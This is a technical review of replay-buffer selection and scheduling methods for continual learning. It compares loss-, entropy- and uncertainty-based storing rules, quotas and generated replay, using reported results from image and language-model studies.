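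Loss can also be a poor guide to accuracy when the replay data is the model's own. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.99 to 0.70, the loss rises by 0.35 but the answer stays the same, while a much smaller rise can make an answer wrong if another answer was almost as probable. One of the paper's baselines averages the weights of the pretrained Nemotron model and the version trained only on legal text, with 60% from the latter. Its general loss rose by 0.256, about ten times as much as with fixed replay at 50%, yet its accuracy fell by 3.0 points, compared with 3.6 for fixed replay. A rule that replays the examples whose loss has risen most is therefore optimising a rough proxy for the abilities that developers want to keep.

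### Timing replay by how far the model has moved

If timing accounts for much of the gain, a method could schedule replay carefully and choose the examples at random. *FOREVER* does this for instruction tuning. It borrows a schedule from human revision, with reviews at growing intervals (after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days), but measures time by the total size of the weight updates. One "day" is the total over the first 24 steps of a task. If that total is 6, replay happens when the running total reaches 6, 12, 24, 42 and 90. At each replay, the method also adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their values at the end of the previous task. The penalty is stronger when the weights are changing fast.

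The paper compared schedules with the same total replay, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one ordering of 15 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. Negative backward transfer means scores on earlier tasks fell.

| Replay at "day" | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15, … | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 42.3 | −2.6 |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 41.5 | −3.2 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, … | 40.9 | −3.6 |
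| 15, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 37.2 | −7.8 |

Growing gaps beat equal gaps by up to 1.6 points, and the exact pattern makes little difference. The last row is weaker evidence against saving replay for later than it looks, because the method triggers a replay whenever the distance has passed the next number on the list. Taken literally, the reversed list would wait until day 15 and then replay at five steps in a row, instead of increasing replay gradually. In a separate test, replaying only after the new task had finished scored 40.9, slightly above replay at fixed intervals (40.1), but led to more forgetting.

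*FOREVER* thus replays most at the start of a task, while the competition in *Replay on Demand* begins with no replay and ends with the most. The settings may explain the difference. *FOREVER* uses small tasks in which the weights change fastest in the first steps, while the continued-pretraining runs in *Replay on Demand* had almost 3,000 steps to repair early damage. Neither paper tested the other's schedule.

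Measuring time by distance instead of steps added 1.2 points (42.5 against 41.3). The two methods schedule replay at similar times. Measured by distance, the replay for day 7 came between steps 140 and 180, depending on the task. If 24 steps counted as a day, it would always come at step 168. Distance travelled is also an indirect sign of forgetting, as the paper acknowledges. Weights that move back and forth can cover a lot of distance and end up close to where they began, and the calculation doesn't use any old examples.

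### Reviewing texts like flashcards

Atreya and colleagues schedule each text's reviews separately, using SuperMemo-2, an algorithm written for people learning with flashcards. Each time the model trains on a text, the method converts the model's perplexity on it into a grade from 0 to 5. A text graded 4 each time returns after 1, 6, 15 and then 38 steps. A text graded below 3 counts as forgotten and is due again at the next step. The method far outdid uniform replay on questions about older Wikipedia text, and it took only 3.5% longer because training already computes the perplexity.

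The grade depends on the perplexity itself, so it only partly measures change. A list of serial numbers would fail every review and be replayed repeatedly, as it would under a ranking by loss. Unlike that ranking, the timetable also uses the results of earlier reviews, so texts that the model predicts reliably are reviewed at longer intervals.

The results depend heavily on the settings. In a follow-up test, the score on old Wikipedia questions was 49.6% with 20% old text, but 23.6% with 5% and 23.4% with 35%, both below uniform replay's score at 20%. On questions about older program code, multiplying the grading thresholds by 1.5 cut the score from 24.4% to 4.8%, and halving them cut it to 13.2%. A method this sensitive would need careful tuning for every new model. The scheduler may also have replayed a different amount of old text than the uniform baseline, because it gives unused places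 to new text when too few old texts are due, and to old text when there is too little new text.

The gain was smaller on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 51.6% on old Wikipedia questions with the timetable, 46.2% with uniform replay and 43.0% with no replay. Its results on general tests are strange. On grade-school maths problems, it scored 77.6% before the update, 76.7% after training with the timetable, 38.8% with no replay and 6.8% with uniform replay. Atreya and colleagues suggest that unscheduled replay can damage reasoning. They consider an accident less likely because the model's score also collapsed on a second reasoning test, but both scores come from one trained model, so a single bad run would lower both.

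### Reducible loss as a storing rule

Developers who can keep only a small buffer must choose what to store before they see what the model forgets. In *Coreset Selection via Reducible Loss in Continual Learning*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this choice using reducible loss. They want the buffer to be a coreset, a small subset that trains a model about as well as the full dataset would. They argue that even a model trained on all the data learns ambiguous and noisy examples poorly, so storing them is of little use. A high loss therefore counts in favor of storing an example only if training on the full data would lower that loss.

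The reference here represents the best loss the model could reach rather than its own past loss, so the score measures how much the model can still learn from an example. Memorised labelling errors can distort this reference too.

### Choosing what the next task will damage

The remaining approach again uses prediction, but for whole tasks. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 1,024 medical exam questions and tested whether a model could help choose its own replay. The model saw descriptions of four tasks (MMLU, grade-school maths, sentence completion and yes/no reading questions), along with a description and some examples of the medical task, and picked two of the four to replay. A frozen copy of the model then wrote the replay questions and answers.

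They scored each model on four tasks that were not used for replay or for choosing the examples. They measured retention, the percentage of previously correct answers that are still correct after training. Average accuracy can hide forgetting. In one run without replay, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed.

| Replay tasks, 4-billion-parameter model | Retention on other tasks (%) |
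|---|---|
| Two at random | 92.94 |
| Two chosen without knowing the new task | 93.42 |
| Two chosen with knowledge of the new task | 95.69 |

Choosing which tasks to replay with knowledge of the new one raised retention by 2.75 points over random choice, with almost the same gain on the medical questions, and came within 0.32 points of replaying all four tasks. The advantage did not appear in smaller models, where it was −0.76 points at 0.6 billion parameters and about zero at 1.7 billion. Perhaps only the larger model understands the tasks well enough to choose, but it also generated better replay data, and Cho and colleagues did not vary the two separately. Four tasks allow only six pairs, so the selector may also have picked a good pair by chance. The study tested the choice with only one new task.

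They also tested replay with perfect hindsight about what the model would forget. They first trained the 4-billion model on medical questions without replay, found which of four candidate tasks had suffered most, and then repeated the training with 59 examples from that task in place of new ones. The model lost 2.42% of its previously correct answers on the four candidate tasks, compared with 3.02% when the replayed task was chosen at random. Hindsight made no difference on tasks outside the replay, where the losses were 5.01% and 5.00%. Spreading the 59 examples over all four tasks reduced the loss on outside tasks to 3.82%, with the same gain on medical questions as random choice. The figures come from two runs per method and a small update, but in this test, replaying all four tasks preserved the model's other abilities better than replaying only the one it had forgotten most.

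## Should the buffer hold hard or easy examples?

A hard example here is one that the model predicts badly, is unsure about or took a long time to learn. These properties usually occur together, although a confident mistake has a high loss and a low entropy. Methods differ in which examples they store. SuRe keeps those with the highest loss, DynaInst keeps both the highest-entropy and lowest-entropy examples from each task, and much of the work on images favours typical examples that the model finds easy.

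### Why each choice makes sense

The argument for hard examples is that a model forgets them first. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, trained ten networks on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and then on the other 50, without replay. They measured how fast a network learned each image by the share of training passes on which it classified the image correctly. The faster the networks had learned an image, the more of them still recognised it after the second task (r = 0.995, although averaging over groups of images makes such a correlation look stronger).

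The argument for easy examples is that a small buffer should hold the examples that best represent each class. If it has room for five images of birds, five ordinary ones show the model what most birds look like, while five odd ones (a wing in close-up, a bird against a cluttered background) teach it little about the rest of the class. Outliers and mislabelled images also tend to rank as hard, so choosing hard examples can fill the buffer with them instead of more useful ones. Hurtado, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues add in *Memory Population in Continual Learning via Outlier Elimination* that a model needs a lot of training to learn a complicated part of the decision boundary, so a few examples from it do not help much.

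The examples that a model forgets most easily are not necessarily the best ones to store, because replay may help other examples more. Suppose replay raises the share of images that the model remembers after later training from 95% to 97% for the fastest-learned images, from 40% to 70% for those in the middle, and from 5% to 10% for the slowest. The model forgets the slowest-learned images most, but replay helps the middle group most. Hacohen and Tuytelaars used this idea in a rule called Goldilocks, which discards the fastest-learned and slowest-learned images of a task and stores a random sample of the rest.

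With a buffer of 4% of the data, final accuracy on the two CIFAR-100 tasks was 71.5% with Goldilocks, 69.0% with a random buffer and 64.3% with the highest-entropy images. The best mixture of examples for the first task also hardly changed when the second task changed to other classes, recognising rotated images, or random labels. This is encouraging for rules that decide which examples to store, because they have to choose before the next task is known.

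### Storing the least uncertain images

Serra and colleagues compared storing the most uncertain examples with storing the least uncertain, using seven uncertainty scores. They trained a small version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on batches of ten images, using each batch once. They divided CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 into five tasks, each with new classes. After every batch, the method pooled the new images of each class with the stored ones, scored them all, and kept the most uncertain, the least uncertain or a selection evenly spaced across the ranking. Each class had its own share of the buffer, and the method picked images for replay at random from the buffer, so the results mostly reflect which images the buffer held.

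The table shows two of the scores. Accuracy is the final average over all tasks, and each figure is an average of three runs.

| Storing rule | CIFAR-10, 1,000 places: accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | CIFAR-100, 2,000 places: accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 36.5 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 22.7 |
| Highest entropy | 26.6 | 71.7 | 14.2 | 20.9 |
| Lowest entropy | 35.8 | 42.7 | 14.4 | 17.4 |
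| Highest Bregman information | 28.6 | 69.0 | 14.5 | 20.9 |
| Lowest Bregman information | 40.4 | 37.8 | 17.0 | 13.3 |

On CIFAR-10, storing the least uncertain images led to less forgetting than storing the most uncertain ones for every score, by 4 to 31 points. The same was true in 12 of 14 comparisons on CIFAR-100. The exceptions were the margin with a buffer of 1,000 images and the ratio of the two highest probabilities with a buffer of 2,000, where storing the most uncertain images did better by about a point or less. The evenly spaced selection fell between the other two on CIFAR-10 for most scores, but on CIFAR-100 with a buffer of 1,000 it had the lowest accuracy of the three for six of the seven scores.

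The accuracy results are weaker than the forgetting results. On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 places in the buffer, reservoir sampling reached 14.2%, and none of the 21 combinations of score and selection beat it. With 2,000 places, only keeping the examples with the lowest Bregman information beat reservoir sampling, by 0.2 points, although forgetting was nine points lower. If forgetting falls while final accuracy stays the same, the model must have learned some tasks less well. Serra and colleagues note that a version of their network with dropout forgot little because it had learned little. The same is partly true of Bregman information on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 places it improved both accuracy and forgetting.

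### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

Serra and colleagues think Bregman information does better than entropy because it reflects uncertainty in the model more than uncertainty in the data. Uncertainty in the data is high near the boundary between classes, and uncertainty in the model is high where the model has seen few similar examples.

Predictive entropy and model uncertainty can differ on which images are typical. For example, a model may confidently classify a cartoon bird in a set of photographs as a bird because it looks nothing like a cat or a lorry, so its predictive entropy is low. But model uncertainty should be high because the training data contains almost nothing like it. A rule that stores the lowest-entropy images could therefore keep the cartoon as a typical bird, while a rule based on model uncertainty should favour images that resemble many others in the class.

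The results support using Bregman information more clearly than they support the explanation for why it works. The score measured how much the model's predictions differed across altered copies of an image, which is only a stand-in for the model's lack of knowledge. The dropout version, which comes closer to comparing different versions of the model, was usually less accurate than storing examples at random. Serra and colleagues think one pass over the data was too short for a network with dropout to learn properly, so this was not a fair test of model uncertainty either.

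They then tested keeping the least uncertain images on unbalanced data, in which the older tasks had more examples. In these long-tailed versions of the CIFAR datasets, the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 with a buffer of 200 images, accuracy was 30.4% with Bregman information, 31.3% with lowest entropy and 22.1% with reservoir sampling. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, the gain over reservoir sampling was about one point or less.

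The medical test used microscope images of eight types of blood cell. With 160 places in the buffer, accuracy was 71.9% with Bregman information, 70.1% with a random class-balanced buffer and 64.1% with a plain reservoir. Forgetting was 8.7 points with Bregman information, 29.6 with the class-balanced buffer and 28.5 with the reservoir. With 40 places, the reservoir was slightly more accurate than Bregman information (58.8% against 58.1%). Excluding the dropout version, Bregman information had the least forgetting of all the scores in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and buffer size, and the highest accuracy in seven. It roughly tripled the training time on CIFAR-10, from 42 to 132 seconds.

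### Removing outliers and keeping variety

Storing only the most typical examples can fill a buffer with near-copies, so Hurtado and colleagues remove outliers and then sample at random. They score each image by the share of its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation that have the same label. If three of a camel image's ten nearest neighbours are camels, its score is 0.3. They drop every image that scores below a threshold and fill the buffer with a class-balanced random sample of the rest.

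They compared this with several other rules, using five buffer places per class and ten passes over each task. The third dataset, CORe50, contains video frames of objects. The figures are final accuracy in per cent.

| Storing rule, balanced across classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.1 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Highest loss | 18.8 | 11.1 | 15.2 |
| Lowest loss | 20.7 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
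| Closest to the class average | 24.7 | 17.7 | 26.1 |
| Outliers removed, then random | 24.7 | 19.1 | 26.3 |
| Only the images with the most same-label neighbours | 25.3 | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| Only the images with the fewest same-label neighbours | 20.0 | 13.0 | 23.4 |

Storing the highest-loss images was 4 to 10 points worse than storing random ones. But storing the lowest-loss images beat random storage only on CIFAR-100, so choosing easy examples does not always help. On CORe50, the images with the most same-label neighbours did worse than those with the fewest, probably because the most typical frames of a video are almost identical. Removing the outliers and then sampling at random did better than random sampling alone on all three datasets.

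Pereira, Aguilar and Radeva, in *Uncertainty-Driven Past-Sample Selection for Replay-Based Continual Learning*, reached a similar result in 2025 with a network pretrained on a large image collection. They trained it for 10 to 120 passes per task and stored 10% of each task. The network produces an amount of evidence for each class, and with $K$ classes and total evidence $E$, the uncertainty is

$$u=\frac{K}{K+E}$$

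With ten classes, an image with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1, and an image with total evidence of 90 has an uncertainty of 0.1. Discarding the most uncertain 20% of images and sampling the rest at random raised accuracy from 89.3% to 89.8% on CIFAR-10, from 55.4% to 56.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 48.6% to 50.8% on a set of food photographs. These gains are similar to or smaller than the variation between runs. Storing only the least uncertain images did about as well on CIFAR-100 and the food photographs, but was three points less accurate than random storage on CIFAR-10.

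### Earlier tests that favoured hard examples

Two earlier studies of images instead leaned toward hard examples. In the 2022 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the buffer kept all earlier images. At each step, the method drew a random group of them and replayed the hardest or easiest, as scored by confidence, entropy, margin or mutual information. On CIFAR-10, replaying hard images gave 0.1 to 0.9 points more accuracy than replaying easy ones and 1.0 to 2.7 points less forgetting. On MiniImagenet, a more varied set of photographs, hard images gave higher accuracy when scored by confidence, entropy or margin, but easy images did when scored by mutual information.

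These gaps are mostly within the variation between runs. Random replay reached only 33.9% on CIFAR-10, about six points below both the easy and the hard selections. Because opposite selections improved on random replay by almost the same amount, the gain may have come from something else the scored methods had in common. Mutual information led to the least forgetting on both datasets, but it took about 2.6 times as long as entropy on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 times as long on MiniImagenet. On a robot-vision dataset with 121 classes in every task, it led to slightly more forgetting than random replay.

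Hayes and Kanan (2021), in *Selective Replay Enhances Learning in Online Continual Analogical Reasoning*, trained a network on visual puzzles in which it picks the image that completes a grid of nine. Each of the seven tasks used a different kind of puzzle. The network trained on the first kind in the usual way, then saw each later puzzle once, along with 32 old ones from an unlimited buffer.

All four rules that favoured hard puzzles beat random replay. Favouring high-loss puzzles gave a final accuracy of 77.6%, compared with 75.2% for random replay. The best rule, at 79.0%, favoured the puzzles that the network had replayed least often, regardless of difficulty. When the researchers balanced replay across tasks, the high-loss rule's lead over random replay shrank from 2.4 points to 0.5, so much of its advantage seems to have come from spreading replay more evenly. The researchers did not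 test a rule that favoured easy puzzles.

Both studies tested rules for retrieving examples with all the old data available, whereas the results in favour of easy or typical images come from rules for storing them. Retrieving a hard example is less risky than storing one, because the rest of the old data is still available. Serra and colleagues argue that retrieving by uncertainty works only if the buffer was filled at random, and that scoring a whole buffer during training may take too much computation.

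### Uniform, similar and hard replay in a language model

In experiments by Pu and colleagues, uniform replay scored slightly higher than hard replay, which picks the examples with the largest alignment error. Alignment error is the mismatch between the model's representations of a description and of the matching regular expression. The model can still answer correctly when this error is large. They also tested content-based replay, which picks the stored examples whose internal representations are most similar to those of the current batch.

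With the same amount of computation, average accuracy over five runs was 85.0% with uniform replay, 83.7% with content-based replay, 83.4% with hard replay and 68.8% with no replay. The standard deviation was 0.5 points for uniform replay and 1.5 for content-based replay, so the differences between the three replay rules are small and uncertain.

Uniform replay leaned somewhat towards hard examples, because all three rules shared a memory that favoured them. When the memory was full, it discarded the example with the lowest score, which was the alignment error divided by one plus the number of times the model had replayed the example. In a separate test with content-based replay, accuracy was 84.2% with a memory of ten examples and 85.0% with 10,000, which suggests that a selection rule has little left to improve. The study had no easy-replay rule and no sequence of tasks, so it cannot settle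 whether a buffer against forgetting should hold hard or easy examples.

### Why images and language may differ

The few results on language models differ from the pattern in images. SuRe's high-loss buffer beat a plain reservoir by three points on fifteen text-classification tasks. In DynaInst's tests, storing only high-entropy examples beat storing only low-entropy ones in three of four comparisons, by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Storing the examples closest to their class average worked well for Hurtado and colleagues, but in Araujo and colleagues' BERT experiments it scored nine points below the reservoir on text classification.

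The number of training passes does not seem to explain why storing hard examples did worse than random storage in these image studies. Image studies often train on each example once, which might keep the network from learning the hard ones properly. But Hurtado and colleagues found that high-loss storage on CIFAR-100 was worse than balanced random storage by 5.7 points after one pass, 4.5 after five and 4.8 after ten. Hacohen and Tuytelaars used 100 passes, and storing the highest-entropy images still did worse than random storage.

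Buffer size has a clearer effect. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, ranked images by the training step after which the network always classified them correctly. They used this ranking in place of a memorisation score, which takes more computation and measures how much the probability of the correct label drops if the image is left out of training. With a buffer of 500 CIFAR-100 images, or five per class, accuracy was 25.9% with the easiest images, 23.6% with images of middling difficulty, 22.4% with a balanced random selection and 17.3% with the hardest images.

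As the buffer grew, the hardest images became more useful. With 2,000 places, the easiest images still beat the middle group by 1.7 points, but with 5,000 or more the two were about equal. Giving a tenth of the places to the hardest images changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.4 points at the sizes they tried, less than the variation between runs. Hacohen and Tuytelaars found a similar trend on CIFAR-100: the highest-entropy images were 4.8 points worse than random ones with a 4% buffer and 1.3 points worse with a 40% buffer.

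But buffer size cannot explain why SuRe's hard examples did well. By the end of the fifteen tasks, SuRe's buffer has room for 20 examples per task, or one or two for each of DBpedia's fourteen classes. Judging by the image results, storing hard examples in a buffer that small should clearly hurt performance.

Pretraining is a more plausible reason. The image networks of Serra and colleagues reached about 17% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so they were failing on ordinary images and may have needed typical examples. A pretrained language model may retain the typical cases of a task without replay, in which case storing them wastes space in the buffer. The results of Pereira and colleagues loosely fit this idea. With their pretrained network, storing only the least uncertain images hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random storage reached 89%, and helped slightly on CIFAR-100, where random storage reached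 55%. But the CIFAR-10 buffer also held ten times as many images per class, and the study did not test storing the most uncertain images. A proper test would train the same network with and without pretraining and compare storing the most and least uncertain examples in each case.

Label noise could matter too, since hard examples are a worse choice when many of them are mislabelled. Sun and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels, but only for images and with a score based on how much the loss rises after an update. Nobody seems to have tested whether noise explains the difference between images and language.

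The remaining explanation, which direct evidence supports, is that "hard" means different things in the two fields. Image researchers score the prediction of a label, whereas SuRe's hard examples are largely unusual texts, which the model may well classify correctly. When Hazard and colleagues ranked examples by the loss on the label alone, accuracy on the fifteen tasks fell eight points below the reservoir's, so hard examples as defined for images did badly in language as well.

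Hazard and colleagues attribute the poor results of hard examples to classes that never entered the buffer. Missing classes can't fully explain the results for images, because both Serra and colleagues and Hurtado and colleagues gave every class equal space and hard examples still did worse. Ranking texts by label loss, with a quota for each class, would show whether hard examples did worse in language because classes were missing or because of the examples themselves.

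## When selection beats a balanced random buffer

SuRe's three-point lead over reservoir sampling on fifteen text-classification tasks may come partly from its quotas and from when it updates the buffer. Hazard and colleagues also tested a random buffer with the same quotas, so we can estimate how much of the lead comes from ranking examples by loss.

### Splitting the three-point lead

The control buffer picks each task's examples at random, gives every task equal space and adds the examples after training on that task. The table compares it with a plain reservoir and with a buffer that has the same quotas and update time but keeps the highest-loss examples. Each figure is T5-large's final average accuracy over nine runs, three in each of three task orders. The last two columns show the gain from adding quotas and end-of-task updates to a random buffer, and the further gain from ranking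 by loss.

| Buffer places, replay ratio | Reservoir (%) | Random with quotas (%) | Highest loss with quotas (%) | Gain from quotas and timing | Gain from loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 1:4 | 69.82 | 71.54 | 71.37 | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| 300, 1:4 | 70.60 | 72.26 | 73.00 | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| 500, 1:4 | 69.10 | 72.41 | 73.10 | +3.3 | +0.7 |
| 1,500, 1:4 | 70.70 | 73.04 | 74.58 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| 300, 1:2 | 70.96 | 73.35 | 74.22 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
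| 300, 1:8 | 70.33 | 69.10 | 70.70 | −1.2 | +1.6 |
| 300, 1:16 | 66.25 | 66.62 | 68.36 | +0.4 | +1.7 |

Hazard and colleagues give a buffer of 300 examples and a 1:2 ratio as the settings for their main results. With these values, the ranking accounts for about a quarter of the lead over the reservoir. Averaged over the seven settings, quotas and timing add 1.5 points and the ranking adds 1.0.

The ranking helps least in the smallest buffer, even though a careful choice should matter most there. By the end of the sequence, a buffer of 150 places holds ten examples per task, the 1% with the highest loss, while a buffer of 1,500 holds the top 10%. The top 1% probably contains a larger share of odd texts that teach the model little. Hard images were also least useful in the smallest buffers.

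The ranking also helps more when replay is scarce. At a ratio of 1:16, each new task of 1,000 examples comes with about 62 replayed ones, so by the fifteenth task the model sees only four or five examples from each earlier task. This fits Hazard and colleagues' argument that replaying a high-loss example gives more protection. But at 1:8, the ranking looks good partly because the balanced random buffer did unusually badly, and the loss-ranked buffer was only 0.4 points ahead of the plain reservoir.

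It is not obvious why quotas should help when all the tasks are the same size, because a 300-place reservoir is already fairly balanced, with about 20 examples of each task, typically give or take four. Hazard and colleagues suspect that some classes are missing from the reservoir, but random draws within a quota are about as likely to miss a class. The timing of buffer updates may matter more. A reservoir admits examples of the current task while the model is still training on it, and replaying them leaves less replay for older tasks. No control separates the effect of the quotas from the effect of the timing.

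The 18-point lead in the Llama trial has no matched control, so nobody knows how much of it comes from quotas.

### Storing before or after training

Hazard and colleagues also varied when SuRe scores a task's examples and when it stores them.

| Scored | Stored | 4 tasks (%) | 15 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | 77.2 | 72.1 |
| Before training | After training | 75.5 | 73.0 |
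| After training | After training | 76.5 | 73.1 |

On fifteen tasks, storing the examples later added 0.9 points, while scoring them later added 0.1. But on four tasks, storing them before training worked best.

A simple calculation suggests why. If the buffer takes in a task's examples before training on that task, some of the replay goes to examples the model is already learning. With equal quotas and random draws, this share is a half during the second task, a third during the third and so on. It averages 36% over the second to fourth tasks of the short sequence and 17% over the second to fifteenth tasks of the long one. Storing early therefore helps the model learn the current task but protects older tasks less. This fits the forgetting results on fifteen tasks, where storing after training reduced forgetting from 2.7 points to 0.4, though average performance during the sequence fell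 from 74.8% to 73.4%.

The timing of buffer updates can therefore change accuracy about as much as the ranking does. If a study stores random examples before training and ranked examples after it, or the reverse, the difference in timing could create or hide a one-point lead.

### Variation between runs

Hazard and colleagues report no standard deviations, even in the appendix, but their tables allow a rough estimate of the noise. The plain reservoir scored 70.6% with room for 300 examples, 69.1% with 500 and 70.7% with 1,500. A larger reservoir should not score lower, so averages over nine runs can apparently vary by about 1.5 points by chance.

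Scores for what should be the same set-up also differ between the main results and the control tables. With 300 places and a 1:2 ratio, the reservoir scored 69.1% in the main results and 71.0% in the controls. SuRe with storage after training scored 73.1% and 74.2%, so its lead over the reservoir was 4.0 points in the main results and 3.3 in the controls.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. In the text, loss ranking beats random storage by 2.48 points at a 1:16 ratio with averaged weights, but in the table the lead is 1.08 points. Two tables also give different results for the same configuration, 74.56% and 75.01%.

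An average lead of one point is small compared with this variation, but the lead is positive in six of the seven settings. It is similar with averaged weights, ranging from −0.4 to 2.0 points and averaging 1.1. The seven settings share the same tasks and orders, so they are not independent tests. Ranking by loss probably helps by about a point on this sequence.

### Quotas and ranking in a language agent

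*From Acting to Learning* (Yan, Jie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when training a model on a single kind of data, with no earlier task to protect. The study fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on records of successful actions in a text-based simulation of household chores. The records came from two pools, and every model trained on 768 examples, counting repeats. Some selection rules had to keep a fixed mixture of tasks and actions, while others could choose freely. Each score in the table is the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over eight random initialisations and two sampling seeds. Before training, the model completed 67.2% of test tasks.

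| Rule | Pool 1, quotas | Pool 1, free choice | Pool 2, quotas | Pool 2, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3 | 73.2 | 68.7 | 67.2 |
| Highest loss | 78.9 | 77.3 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| Best gradient match | 77.3 | 81.4 | 71.9 | 73.2 |

With free choice, selecting by loss beat random selection by 4.2 points in the first pool and 1.9 in the second. With quotas, it led by 1.6 points in the first pool and trailed by 0.2 in the second. As with SuRe, much of the apparent advantage of ranking by loss came from a better mixture of tasks.

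The gradient rule did better without quotas. It favours records that would change the weights in the same direction as 40 example actions from the kinds of task in the test. Without quotas, it beat random selection by 8.3 and 6.0 points, and by 5.0 and 9.1 on a second set of test tasks. With quotas, the leads were zero and 3.2 points. Quotas can therefore make selection by a good score worse, even though they can improve selection by a poor one.

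The gradient rule used examples of what the test would require. A replay rule might lack that advantage, because a developer trying to preserve a model's general abilities may not have examples of all of them. The gradient rule's choices may also partly reflect the length of the records. Yan and colleagues could not control for this, and when they tried to match records by length, at most 18% of the difference in gradient scores remained. They did not test whether the model forgot anything.

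Smaller comparisons of replay rules are less conclusive. *FAER* (2026) tested three ways of choosing recorded attempts to replay, with three runs each. Accuracy was 79.6% with the best rule, 77.9% with uniform choice and 80.1% with no further training. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly five or six points, so it would have missed an effect the size of SuRe's. In *SPRInG* (2026), which adapts a model to individual users, keeping the highest-scoring examples gave a word-overlap score of 0.351 on one writing task, compared with 0.335 for a random buffer. In a second configuration, the scores were 0.350 and 0.345.

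Scored replay had a clearer advantage in *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a model learns from rewards. The method filters the old prompts, then replays those whose answers have changed most in likelihood. It beat both random selection and choosing the prompts on which accuracy had risen most. Removing the filter lowered final accuracy more than removing any other component, so filtering the prompts seems to have mattered at least as much as ranking them.

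### When replay is plentiful

A replay buffer is small, so it can hold only some of the old examples. Language models can sometimes avoid this limit by generating their own replay data, which removes the need to store or rank old examples. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before training on the new task, sample text from it using only a start-of-document marker as the prompt, and mix that text into training.

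The samples are a random sample of the model's own behaviour, and training on them directly discourages the model from changing. If $p_\pi$ is the frozen model's distribution over texts and $p_\theta$ the current model's, the average loss on generated text is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\pi}\big[-\ln p_\theta(x)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_\theta)+H(p_\pi)$$

The entropy $H(p_\pi)$ is fixed, so lowering the loss means reducing the distance between the two models' predictions. For example, suppose the frozen model gives three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the current model gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The average loss is 0.52, of which 0.39 is entropy and 0.12 is distance.

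Marek and colleagues trained a 2-million-parameter model on four arithmetic and sorting tasks, one after another. Without replay, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed, but with generated replay it forgot nothing. A 205-million-parameter model, pretrained on educational web text and then fine-tuned on maths, forgot roughly as little with generated text as with real pretraining data.

The type of replay loss can matter more than the source of the text. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write code for designing computer chips. In one set of runs, they replayed another model's pretraining data. Replaying it with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model was learning unfamiliar text. With a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, the same data prevented almost all of the forgetting.

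Generated replay fails when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained one 6-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish text. The model trained on less data learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The model trained on more data could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, however strong the replay penalty was. No choice of examples can remove this trade-off, though it could affect which abilities the model loses. Marek and colleagues did not test a selection rule, and most of their experiments used very small models and one new task.

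Cho and colleagues found further evidence that replaying several tasks helps more than replaying one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on C-STANCE, a classification task, and measured accuracy on four tasks that they never replayed. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 points when the model replayed a single earlier task. It rose by 1.1 points when the model replayed generated examples from four tasks, with almost the same gain on the new task.

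The learning rate can have a much larger effect than either. In a test without replay, Cho and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 examples at five learning rates. The model still got 97.0% of its previously correct answers on the four other tasks right at the lowest rate, compared with 32.9% at the highest, which was 100 times larger. The lowest rate also gave the largest gain on the new task. For comparison, an informed choice of which tasks to replay improved retention by 2.75 points in their 4-billion-parameter model.

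Random replay also works when developers keep all of the old data on disk. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* trained a 1-billion-parameter model on English, French and German in turn. Between the end of English training and the end of German training, the model's loss on English rose by 0.70 without replay, by 0.28 when a quarter of each batch was old text, and by 0.20 when half of it was.

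For the 6-billion-parameter model, the corresponding rises were only 0.10, 0.10 and 0.07, so a better rule had little forgetting to prevent. Average final loss over the three languages still fell from 1.47 without replay to 1.08 with a quarter of old text. Most of the difference on English had appeared by the end of the first stage, when the loss was 1.90 without replay and 1.20 with it. This is odd because the model had no earlier language to replay then, and the paper does not explain it.

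Random replay also improved when the researchers stabilised training with a method called Reptile. Every 500 batches, they moved the weights back so that only a tenth of the change since the last such step remained. When old text made up a quarter of the training data, this lowered the 6-billion-parameter model's average final loss from 1.08 to 0.91. Raising the share of old text to a half instead lowered the loss only to 0.97 and used 50% more computation. Ranking the old texts might have added little, since in *Replay on Demand* ranking did no better than random choice at a fixed replay share.

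### What each score costs

The table estimates the extra computation for fifteen tasks of 1,000 examples each, with one training pass over each task. It assumes that training on an example takes three times as much computation as making a prediction for it. The extra computation is given as a percentage of the computation needed to train on the new data once.

| Rule | What it adds | Extra computation |
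|---|---|---|
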